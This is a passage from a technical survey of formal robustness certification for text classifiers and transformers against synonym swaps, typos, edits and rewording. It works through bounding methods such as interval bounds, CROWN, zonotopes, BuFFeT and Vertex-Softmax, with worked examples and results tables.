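With normal training, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed one review's predicted label. Adding four random variants of each review to the training data raised the convolutional model's accuracy under attack to only 35.2%. Training with bounds worked much better, but accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours and could not prove that any prediction would stay the same.

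Huang and colleagues limited the number of changes, which let them compare their bounds with exhaustive testing. They used shallow convolutional networks on SST (sentences from film reviews) and AG News (news articles). They defined a typo as replacing a character with one specific neighbour on the keyboard. A single SST sentence had as many as 1,436,026 variants with up to three typos, and at most 5,136 with up to three synonym substitutions.

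The typo results show that testing with an attack can greatly overstate robustness. Huang and colleagues trained one network on harmful variants found by an attack called HotFlip, and it classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under that attack. Exhaustive testing found that it classified only 25.8% correctly for every variant. The network trained with interval bounds reached 73.1% on both measures, though its accuracy on unchanged text was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after normal training. In one case that HotFlip missed, a network changed its label for "you've seen them a million times" when "seen" became "sern".

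Synonyms made less difference in these experiments. After normal training, 69.8% of SST sentences were already classified correctly under all permitted substitutions, and training with bounds raised this to 76.5%. Jia and colleagues probably got different results because their sets of possible inputs were larger. Their reviews could be hundreds of words long, and every word with a synonym could change at once.

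In both studies, interval bounds certified few examples for normally trained networks, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be even looser for deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT, an encoder transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

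### Insertions, deletions and new tokens

Synonym lists don't cover missing letters, extra words or stray punctuation. The standard measure for such changes is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of characters, tokens or words into another. The perturbation set is then every sequence within r edits of the original. For example, "ordered" and "oderred" are two edits apart, since one can delete the first "r" and insert another later in the word.

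What a proof covers depends on which edits the set allows. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines the set for any combination of insertion, deletion and substitution, and notes that the distance from one text to another may differ from the distance back if deletion is allowed without insertion. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that r insertions can turn one text into another exactly when r deletions can reverse the change. A proof that covers words a user leaves out therefore doesn't cover words a user adds.

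No single box around the original input can contain all these sequences. A box for ten embeddings contains only sequences of ten embeddings, and one insertion makes eleven. Padding every prompt to a fixed length keeps the number of vectors constant, but an insertion still shifts every word after it. If someone puts "Please" in front of "tell me which is larger", the edit distance in words is 1, but every position that held a word now holds a different one. The model also adds information about position, so a word that has moved enters the first layer as a different vector.

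Character edits are hard to describe with a box even when the text's length stays the same. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if any character can be replaced by any other, the box has to allow every character at every position. It then contains every possible text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all those texts the same label.

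A verifier could use a separate set of boxes for each pattern of insertions. A 20-word prompt has 21 places for one extra word, so it needs 21 sets. Each set has a wide box for the new word and exact embeddings for the rest. Three extra words require 1,771 sets, and ten require about 30 million. This approach is practical only for a few insertions, and only if the added words come from a short list, since a box around the whole vocabulary would be too wide.

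Tokenisation adds a complication, because a limit on character edits doesn't translate directly into a limit on token edits. The tokeniser, the software that cuts a prompt into tokens, might keep "larger" whole but split "lagrer" into three pieces, so a small typo replaces one token and inserts two more. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to verifying transformers against edits. They suggest computing a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser, which here would mean the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause.

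Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the prompt's length. The 2019 models had one embedding per word, so a substitution never changed the length. In a current language model, a common word may be one token while its rarer synonym is three. A verifier must then either restrict its lists to synonyms with the same number of tokens or treat each combination of lengths as a separate case.

### Certificates for edit distance

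Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify edits without a box. Their method, LipsLev, computes a bound G on how much a single edit can change the margin, so G is a Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to edit distance. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, any two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, so the label is certified for up to two edits. Certification takes one run of the model.

To find G, they bound each layer's effect and multiply the bounds. They need a distance that also works for hidden layers, where the sequence consists of vectors instead of characters. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. One character edit therefore changes the embedded sequence by at most the largest embedding norm or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer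 multiplies this change by at most the sum of the norms of its weight matrices. Shifted text causes no difficulty because a convolution applies the same weights at every position and the model adds up all positions before it classifies.

In networks with ordinary training, G was between 129 and 2,850 on SST-2, a version of SST with two labels, and the method certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore trained networks that divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. The best of these on AG News classified 74.8% of articles correctly. The method certified that 38.8% of articles would still be classified correctly after any single character edit, and 13.9% after any two. Exhaustive testing showed that 62.1% were robust to one edit, so the method failed to certify more than a third of the robust articles. Certification took about 0.01 seconds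 per article, and the exhaustive test took 29 seconds.

Making single-layer networks certifiable lowered their validation accuracy on SST-2 from 86 to 89% with ordinary training to between 63 and 67%. A classifier that always gives the same label scores about 56%. The method also doesn't extend directly to transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed around such constants, calls LipsLev "a first step" for text, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses it to explain how such certificates can work for language. Other recent certificates for edit distance, including the one in *AdaptDel*, rely on random deletion and apply to a randomised version of the model.

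### Templates and layouts

Format changes are often easier to describe than wording changes. A template is a fixed text with slots, and its perturbation set contains every way of filling them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates such as "This X movie is not Y Z", where X is a genre, Y an adverb such as "very" and Z a negative adjective. Each slot in a template works like a word with a list of synonyms, so a verifier can enclose the slot's options in a box if they all have the same number of tokens.

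A verifier can treat layouts as a list of K templates. For the question about 2^100 and 10^30, the layouts might differ in whether they use "A)" or "(A)", or in whether the options are on separate lines. With 50 layouts and ten words that can each take nine forms, there are about 174 billion prompts, but the verifier needs only 50 sets of boxes. If only the layout varies, the verifier can just run all 50 prompts.

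Some layout changes also change the correct reply. If the options appear in a different order and 2^100 moves from A to C, a consistent model should reply C. The relation R must then compare the chosen options instead of their letters.

Most work on generated text does not cover sets of this kind. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) check properties of the likely continuations of a prompt, but each check starts from a single prompt. When they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, the models' behaviour changed significantly, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

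### Free paraphrase

Free paraphrase is closest to what users do, but it is the hardest kind of change to describe precisely. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define a linguistic rule as a function that turns a text into a set of new texts, which can add, remove or replace words. An ideal judge, which they call an oracle, must accept each new text as a valid input for the task. No program can do this perfectly, so they suggest templates or human checks. In practice the set again becomes a finite list, and a proof by enumeration covers only the paraphrases that someone wrote down. The boxes in the safeNLP benchmark have a similar limitation.

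Their own definition of semantic robustness relaxes the guarantee instead. A model satisfies it if its average performance on the texts produced by a rule is at most τ below its performance on the original task. With τ = 0.05, a model that is normally 90% accurate needs to average only 85%, so it can fail on many individual paraphrases. The definition also measures correctness, and some rules reverse the meaning of the text. One rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", so the correct label changes.

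## Can linear bounds be carried through the products inside attention?

After enclosing a set of prompts in balls or boxes of embeddings, a verifier must pass these through the model. The linear bounds of earlier verifiers work unchanged in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, because these blocks contain only affine steps and functions of a single number. Attention is harder, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to two features they call cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency.

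Cross-nonlinearity is the multiplication or division of two quantities that both vary with the prompt. It occurs in the attention scores, in the division inside softmax and in the weighted average of the values. Shi and colleagues' main test models have vectors of 256 entries and four heads per layer. If the heads share the entries equally, computing the scores for a 32-token sentence takes 65,536 products per head, and averaging the values takes as many again, for a total of about half a million per layer.

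Cross-position dependency means the output at each position depends on the input at every position. With a 32-position input, backward substitution through a feed-forward block at position 5 involves only that position, but substitution through an attention block brings in all 32 positions of the previous layer, and each of those brings in all 32 of the layer before that. One attention layer of an encoder is therefore enough for a change to a single word to affect every position.

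### Planes around a product

Two lines can enclose a function of one variable, and two planes can enclose a product of two. Suppose the verifier already knows that x lies between l_x and u_x and that y lies between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y can't be negative, and neither can their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and moving everything except xy to the other side gives a plane that is never above xy. Three similar inequalities give the other planes:

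- (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ L₁ = l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.
- (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ L₂ = u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.
- (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ U₁ = u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.
- (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ U₂ = l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

For example, if x ranges over [−1, 1] and y over [0, 2], the lower planes are L₁ = −y and L₂ = 2x + y − 2. The table compares them with the true product at the four corners and the centre of the box.

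| Point (x, y) | xy | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The error of L₁ is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), the expression the derivation started from. It is largest at the corner (1, 2), where it equals the product of the widths, 2 × 2 = 4. L₂ is exact at that corner and has an error of 4 at the opposite corner. If the verifier could use whichever plane is higher at each point, the error would never exceed a quarter of the product of the widths, which is 1 here. Averaged over the box, the error is 1 for each plane alone and 1/3 for the higher of the two.

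Backward substitution needs a single affine expression, though, and the higher of two planes is not a plane. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Shi and colleagues therefore always use L₁ as the lower bound and U₁ as the upper bound. They prove that no other plane has a smaller average error over the box, although L₂ and U₂ do equally well. For a division x/y, they bound 1/y with two lines and then treat the division as a product of x and 1/y.

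The largest error is the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter. These planes are therefore very accurate for tiny perturbations and much less accurate once earlier layers have widened the ranges.

### Forwards through attention, backwards elsewhere

In a transformer with m sub-layers and n positions, CROWN's backward substitution requires a number of coefficient matrices proportional to m²n², because the procedure relates every position in each sub-layer to every position in all the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues avoid most of this cost by working forwards inside attention:

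1. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound on every query, key and value entry. Each bound is a linear function of the embeddings of the changed words only.
2. It encloses each product of a query entry and a key entry between two planes. It then replaces the query and the key in these planes with their own linear bounds, choosing the lower or the upper one according to the sign of the coefficient.
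3. It adds up the results to bound each attention score, and carries these bounds through the exponential and the division in softmax.
4. It bounds the products of attention weights and values in the same way and adds them up.

The result bounds the attention block's output directly in terms of the changed words. Unchanged words are constants, so if one word out of 32 changes, each bound needs coefficients for only one embedding. Later layers still use backward substitution, but only as far as the nearest attention block, where the verifier inserts the stored bounds, which are already in terms of the input. The number of matrices falls by a factor of n, at least when few words change.

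Using the forward procedure everywhere would make the verifier faster still, but the bounds would be looser. At each affine step, the forward procedure multiplies the gap between the upper and lower functions by the absolute values of the weights, so errors from different neurons can only add up. Backward substitution multiplies by the signed weights, so some of the errors can cancel.

Shi and colleagues compared the options on sentiment classifiers for SST and for Yelp, a large set of business reviews. They shrank the models' hidden layers by 75% and changed only one word so that the fully backward method could run. The table gives the average certified radius in Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm) and the computation time.

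| Procedure | Yelp: radius | Yelp: seconds | SST: radius | SST: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined procedure is more than five times as fast as the fully backward one and almost as tight.

### Certified radii fall with depth

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers with one, two and three layers from scratch. They excluded large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they judged too hard to verify tightly, and removed the variance from layer normalisation to make verification easier. In each setting, they took ten test sentences of up to 32 tokens that the model classified correctly. They perturbed one word's embedding at a time, searched for the largest radius they could certify, and averaged the results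 over word positions.

They also tried every word in the vocabulary at the same position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changes the label. That distance is an upper bound on the radius any sound verifier can certify.

| Dataset | Layers | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified with linear bounds | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
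| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Linear bounds are far better than intervals, which lose a factor of 300 to 1,400 with each added layer, but linear bounds also get worse quickly. On Yelp, the certified radius falls from 48% of the upper bound with one layer to 14% with two and 7% with three. The three Yelp models have nearly the same accuracy, and the nearest word that changes the label stays at a distance of about 1, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile models. Some of it could still come from more fragile models, because the label might also change at points between words, which this enumeration doesn't test.

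Results are similar with other ways of measuring distance. With the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the entries, the average certified radius of the three-layer Yelp model is 2% of the upper bound. When two words can move at once, in sentences of up to 16 tokens, the average ℓ2 radius for three layers is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, about half the radius for one word.

Shi and colleagues point out that gaps of about a factor of ten were also common in earlier work on feed-forward networks. That comparison is fair for their shallow models, but the gap for the three-layer Yelp model is already larger, and BERT's standard version has 12 layers.

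Loose bounds can still show which words most affect a model's prediction. A small certified radius for a word suggests that the prediction is sensitive to it. Shi and colleagues checked this against SST's human sentiment ratings for individual words, which run from 0 to 4, by measuring how far each rating was from the neutral value of 2. In a one-layer model, the words with the smallest radii relative to their embedding norms were 0.57 from neutral on average, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by gradient size. The difference was greater for the words ranked least important, which averaged 0.01 from neutral when ranked by radius and 0.40 when ranked by gradient.

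### Zonotopes for attention

Planes are derived as if x and y varied independently, but a query and a key usually depend on the same changed word. Suppose that x = t and y = 1 + t, with t between −1 and 1. The ranges are the same as before, but the product is now t + t², whose minimum is −0.25. Intervals give a lower bound of −2. Substituting for x and y, L₁ becomes −1 − t, whose minimum is also −2, and L₂ becomes 3t − 1, whose minimum is −4. If a classifier's margin were 1.5 + xy, none of these bounds would certify the label, although the true margin is at least 1.25.

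A zonotope does better here because both factors are expressed in terms of the same unknown, t. Their product is t + t², and since t² lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace it with 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The product then becomes 1/2 + t + e/2, which is at least −1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the verifier certifies the label.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues applied this idea to whole transformers in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), using a verifier called DeepT. The unknowns in an ordinary zonotope vary separately, so it describes a box well but not a Euclidean ball, where a large change to one entry leaves less room for changes to the others. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes add a group of unknowns whose combined ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm can be at most 1, so the starting shape can match such a ball exactly. DeepT also has rules for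 passing these shapes through dot products and softmax.

The paper reports certified radii 28 times larger on average than the previous state of the art. It also reports the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which every word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. DeepT certified a high proportion of these texts, in cases where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Synonym substitution is much closer to how people reword prompts than a ball around one embedding is.

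DeepT's advantage over Shi and colleagues' bounds is less clear than the factor of 28 suggests. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is faster than backward propagation but doesn't give better verification results. Both claims could be true if the 28-fold gain is over the combined procedure, whose bounds may get looser relative to the fully backward ones as models get deeper.

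Depth also causes problems for zonotopes, because each product can introduce new unknowns, which the next layer then multiplies together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed a type of zonotope through a four-layer synthetic transformer one layer at a time, and the method failed in every multi-layer test. The paper's alternative replaces all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the original input, and estimates the approximation's error from 30 nearby points. This worked in the tests, but 30 points can miss the largest error, so the result isn't a proof over the whole perturbation set.

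### Blending the two planes

Huang, Wei and colleagues (not the team behind the 2019 typo study) improved the planes. They argue that reducing the error near the worst input matters more than reducing the average error, because verification depends on the lowest margin that the final bound allows. No single plane is best for every property, so a verifier should be able to adjust its planes to the property it is checking.

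Their more successful method takes a weighted average of L₁ and L₂, and likewise of U₁ and U₂. Any such blend is a valid bound and has the same average error as the original planes. In the example with x = t and y = 1 + t, three quarters of L₁ plus one quarter of L₂ is

¾(−1 − t) + ¼(3t − 1) = −1.

The terms in t cancel, and the lower bound rises to −1, the same as the zonotope's. This blend certifies the label, which neither plane can do alone.

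Their other method starts from a curved lower bound that is exact at all four corners of the box. Its average error in the example is 2/3, compared with 1 for a plane. The curve is convex, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound, and the verifier can move the point of contact. But a short calculation shows that each tangent plane lies on or below some blend of L₁ and L₂ over the whole box, so the tangent planes never bound the product more tightly than the best blend.

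For both methods, gradient descent adjusts the parameters of all the products together to raise the lower bound on the margin. The verifier can stop as soon as that bound is positive. Blending starts close to Shi and colleagues' planes and includes them as a special case, so its best setting should never do worse than those planes. The optimisation problem is not convex, however, so the search can miss that setting, and blending sometimes does worse in practice.

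Huang, Wei and colleagues tested classifiers of the same size as Shi and colleagues' main models, with up to three layers, on 20 sentences from each dataset with one word changed. One of the two new methods gave the largest radius in more than 85% of cases. Blending raised the average radius modestly, by less than 1% to about 10% depending on the model and norm. For three-layer models, it raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. In one-layer SST models with the ℓ1 norm, the fixed planes gave the best radius 22 times and blending 21 times. The tangent method had a lower average radius than blending in every setting, and a lower one than the fixed planes in the one-layer SST models under all three norms.

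Checking one radius for a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Finding the largest radius takes about 15 checks, so one word in one sentence can take 25 minutes. The main results are for one changed word, and an appendix covers two. The paper leaves out experiments with more than three because the radii would be too small to compare the methods. Huang, Wei and colleagues note that changing one word makes every position vary from the second attention layer onwards, and conclude that the method can handle changes at all positions. The method can process such changes, but variation that comes from one embedding is much more limited than variation from 32 independent ones.

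### Writing the choice of plane as a ReLU

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same blends by a different route, apparently independently. Their method, BuFFeT, uses the same identity that reduces max-pooling to ReLU:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

In the example, this is −y + ReLU(2x + 2y − 2). Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower line, of slope α, gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, so the choice of slope determines how the two planes are blended. A slope of 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane, and a slope of 1 gives the other. The upper bound works the same way, since min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). It also needs only the ReLU's lower line, because the ReLU is subtracted.

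Liu and colleagues could therefore borrow two existing ways of choosing slopes. r-BuFFeT uses the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input, setting the slope α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if u is smaller. o-BuFFeT searches for good slopes with a gradient-based optimiser, much as α-CROWN does.

As published, the rule always ends in a tie, and the paper doesn't specify how to break it. The formula computes l and u from the ranges of the query and the key alone. Over any such box, L₂ − L₁ runs from −w to w, where w is the product of the two widths. In the example, that is −4 to 4. The results for r-BuFFeT must depend on how the code breaks ties or on some other way of computing the range. The choice doesn't affect soundness.

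Liu and colleagues tested ten encoder classifiers, five for Yelp and five for SST. In each set, four models had one, two, three and six layers respectively, with eight heads and a hidden size of 512. The fifth was TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each model, 1,400 in total. Each task was to find the largest certified ℓ1 radius for one changed word. They used Shi and colleagues' verifier as the baseline.

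The gains grew with depth. With one layer, both versions of BuFFeT were about level with the baseline on SST and slightly ahead on Yelp. With six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's for r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. For TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These are the best results on individual tasks, and typical gains were smaller. In a separate test on the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, o-BuFFeT raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter bound on softmax raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

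r-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline on a few tasks for the six-layer Yelp model and for TinyBERT on both datasets. o-BuFFeT did worse on only one task, for the three-layer Yelp model. Its search begins with random slopes, which can be a poor start. In one example, the margin bound became positive after about 100 steps but didn't overtake the baseline's until about step 600. In another, o-BuFFeT proved a property that the baseline could not, after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's slopes instead, as Huang, Wei and colleagues nearly do.

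The table shows the average time in seconds for one SST task on two graphics processors.

| Model | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across both datasets, o-BuFFeT took between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline. Liu and colleagues observe that this ratio doesn't grow with depth and infer that the method should scale to more complex models. But the baseline takes about 190 times as long with six layers as with one, so o-BuFFeT can still be too slow for deep models even if the ratio stays constant. It needs about 16 minutes per task on the six-layer SST model.

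ReLU methods carry over to attention quite directly once the verifier rewrites the product, and two groups have found that adjustable planes work better than fixed ones. Their certificates are still far from covering a reworded prompt, because all the models were encoder classifiers with two labels and the main experiments let only one embedding vary. For the question about 2^100 and 10^30, a comparable certificate might cover replacing "larger" with a word whose embedding is close enough, but not rephrasing the whole question.

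### Splitting products into cases

Branch and bound carries over less directly. It can be exact for ReLU networks because fixing each ReLU as active or inactive leaves a linear problem, but the ReLU in BuFFeT is part of the bound, not the model. Fixing its state selects L₁ or L₂, but the product remains curved, so the selected plane can still differ from it.

In the example with x = t and y = 1 + t, the ReLU's input, 2x + 2y − 2, equals 4t, so its two states correspond to negative and positive t. With the original planes, the lower bound is −1 in both cases, no better than the best blend. If the verifier also recomputes the planes for the narrower ranges, the overall bound rises to −0.5. For t between −1 and 0, x lies in [−1, 0] and y in [0, 1], and an equal blend of the new planes gives −0.5. For t between 0 and 1, the new L₁ gives 0. Further splits bring the bound closer to the true minimum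 of −0.25.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025) develops this approach in a tool called GenBaB, which can split multiplications as well as activation functions. Where to split a curved function is less obvious than for a ReLU, which has a breakpoint at zero, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and looks them up during verification. Its tests include vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

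An exact solver can instead keep the products as they are. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao et al., 2022) does this for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax, by expressing verification as an optimisation problem with quadratic constraints and whole-number variables. This avoids the error the planes introduce, but Liu and colleagues note that it scales less well than linear bounds.

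## How tightly can the softmax in attention be bounded?

Bounding the products of queries and keys gives a verifier an interval for every attention score. The verifier must then bound the softmax weights computed from these scores and the weighted average of the values. This is harder than bounding an activation function, because each weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Standard relaxations choose bounding lines according to whether a function curves upwards, downwards or both ways over an interval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *GaLileo* that doing this for every score at once could require 3^n cases for n tokens, or about 3.5 billion for 20 tokens.

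A small example shows how much precision different methods lose. Suppose a row has three scores, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each between −1 and 1, and the values at the three positions are 0, 1 and 3. With softmax weights p₁, p₂ and p₃, the verifier needs a lower bound on the weighted average p₂ + 3p₃. In this example, the classifier's margin is that average minus 0.4, so any lower bound above 0.4 certifies the label.

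### What separate bounds lose

The most direct approach is to bound the exponential, the sum and the division one after another. Each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, so the sum of all three lies between 1.10 and 8.15. Dividing the smallest exponential by the largest sum gives a lower bound of 0.045 on each weight. Dividing the largest exponential by the smallest sum gives an upper bound of 2.46, although no weight can exceed 1. The calculation ignores that the exponential in the numerator is also part of the sum in the denominator. With the lower bound on the weight, the average is at least 4 × 0.045 = 0.18.

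Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s₁) removes this problem:

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁) + e^(s₃ − s₁)).

Interval arithmetic now gives the true range of each weight, 0.063 to 0.787, and the bound on the average rises to 0.254. But this bound sets both p₂ and p₃ to 0.063. Since the weights sum to 1, p₁ would have to be 0.873, which is above its maximum of 0.787. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises the bound to 0.340, still too low to certify the label.

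### Curved bounds

Earlier transformer verifiers bounded each exponential between two lines and then did the same for the division, so the second step started from a range that the first had already widened. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, reduce this loss by using curved bounds. They keep a function exact where its curvature suits the bound and replace it with a chord where it does not, which gives a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on each attention weight. A verifier that needs linear bounds can use tangents to these curves, so it linearises only once, at the end.

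Wei and colleagues apply this idea to two ways of writing softmax. The first is the formula above, which combines exponentials with a reciprocal. In the second, they bound the logarithm of the weight and then exponentiate. The table below applies their formulas to a row of two scores, each between −1 and 1, evaluated where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
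|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds (smallest and largest possible weight) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Lines at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponentials and reciprocal, linearised once | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm, linearised once | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The upper bound built from lines at every step is worse here than the constant upper bound. In simulations with score intervals of the same width, Wei and colleagues found that its average error was at least ten times that of the constant bound for weights that tend to be small. They prove that their exponential-reciprocal bounds are never looser than the earlier linear bounds, and that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one. For lower bounds, they prove the logarithmic form's advantage only when the softmax has two scores.

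These bounds made a large difference for three networks with attention that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. When each pixel could change by up to 5/256 of the brightness range, the earlier linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 test images for the medium-sized network, and the best of the new bounds certified 71.6%. The gains were much smaller for a transformer trained on SST-2 to classify the sentiment of text. With changes of up to 0.1 in the embeddings, the certified share rose from 45.0% to 47.2%. With changes of up to 0.02, every method certified 68.8%, so softmax was probably not the main source of looseness in that model.

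### One plane for all the scores

GaLileo, by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind CROWN), bounds softmax in a single step. Each weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. GaLileo reverses the sign of the other scores, so that the weight increases with every input and is lowest at the corner of the box where all the inputs are lowest. The lower plane starts at that corner. Its slope for each input is the smaller of the weight's slope at the corner and its average slope along the edge where only that input changes. GaLileo constructs the upper plane in the same way from the highest corner, so n scores require only 2n slopes.

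In tests on sentiment classifiers, GaLileo's reported certified radii were larger than those from Shi and colleagues' verifier, and its running time was similar. On SST, the average radius was at most 9% larger for three-layer models and 16 to 38% larger for six-layer models. On Yelp, it was up to 2.9 times as large for six-layer models. The reported radii for a zonotope version of GaLileo were larger than DeepT's for three- and twelve-layer models, but mostly smaller for six-layer models.

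However, the published formula doesn't always give a valid bound. Suppose there are two scores, s₁ between 0 and 2 and s₂ between −2 and 0. The first weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0, and the formula gives a slope of 0.190 in magnitude for each score. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2, the lower-bound plane reaches 0.5 + 4 × 0.190 = 1.26, which is above the true weight of 0.982. The plane adds the full gain from moving each score alone, but moving one score raises the weight less once the other has moved. The paper's general proof doesn't account for this. The reported radii are therefore guarantees only if the code uses a different formula, and some of the improvement could come from invalid planes.

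### Checking K + 1 corners

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, bound the weighted average directly instead of bounding each weight first. If the verifier knows only an independent interval for each score, their method finds the exact minimum. Let K be the number of scores, c_j the coefficient of weight j (0, 1 or 3 in the example), and y_j = e^(s_j). The average is then

R = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K),

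where each y_j has its own interval. If every y except y_i is held fixed, this becomes

R = (c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D), with slope (c_i D − A)/(y_i + D)²,

where A and D collect the other terms. The sign of the slope doesn't depend on y_i, so R rises along the whole interval, falls along it or stays constant. One end of the interval is therefore at least as low as any point inside it. Starting from any minimum and moving the scores to their best ends one at a time leads to a corner of the box with the same value.

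There are 2^K corners, but only a few can be the minimum. Let ρ be the minimum value of R. For any choice of scores,

R − ρ = [(c₁ − ρ)y₁ + … + (c_K − ρ)y_K]/(y₁ + … + y_K).

This is never negative and equals zero at the minimum, so the smallest possible numerator is zero. Each term in the numerator involves only one score, so the numerator is smallest when each y_j is at its highest value if c_j is below ρ and at its lowest if c_j is above ρ. If c_j equals ρ, either value works.

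The value of ρ is unknown in advance, but the verifier can sort the coefficients from lowest to highest. At the minimum, the first m scores are then at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, for some m from 0 to K, so there are only K + 1 corners to check. Using running totals, the verifier can check them all in time proportional to K. The sort is the slowest step, taking time proportional to K log K.

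The coefficients in the example are already in order, so there are four candidates:

| Scores set to 1 (the others are −1) | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.333 |
| s₁ | 0.426 |
| s₁ and s₂ | 0.658 |
| All three | 1.333 |

The exact minimum is 0.426, so the margin is at least 0.026 and the label is certified. If tighter bounds on the products, such as those of Liu and colleagues, halved the score intervals to [−0.5, 0.5], the minimum would rise to 0.848.

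### Results on images

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this calculation into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. It uses CROWN to compute the score intervals and a lower bound on each value's contribution to the margin, and uses that bound as the coefficient c_j. Since softmax weights are never negative, replacing each contribution with its lower bound still gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The verifier then finds the minimum for each row of attention and adds the minima.

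They tested it on images and synthetic data, but not on text. Their simplest image models cut a handwritten digit into patches, treat each patch as a token, and apply one attention layer and a linear classifier. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified. The largest pixel change is expressed as a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Task | Tokens | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
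|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
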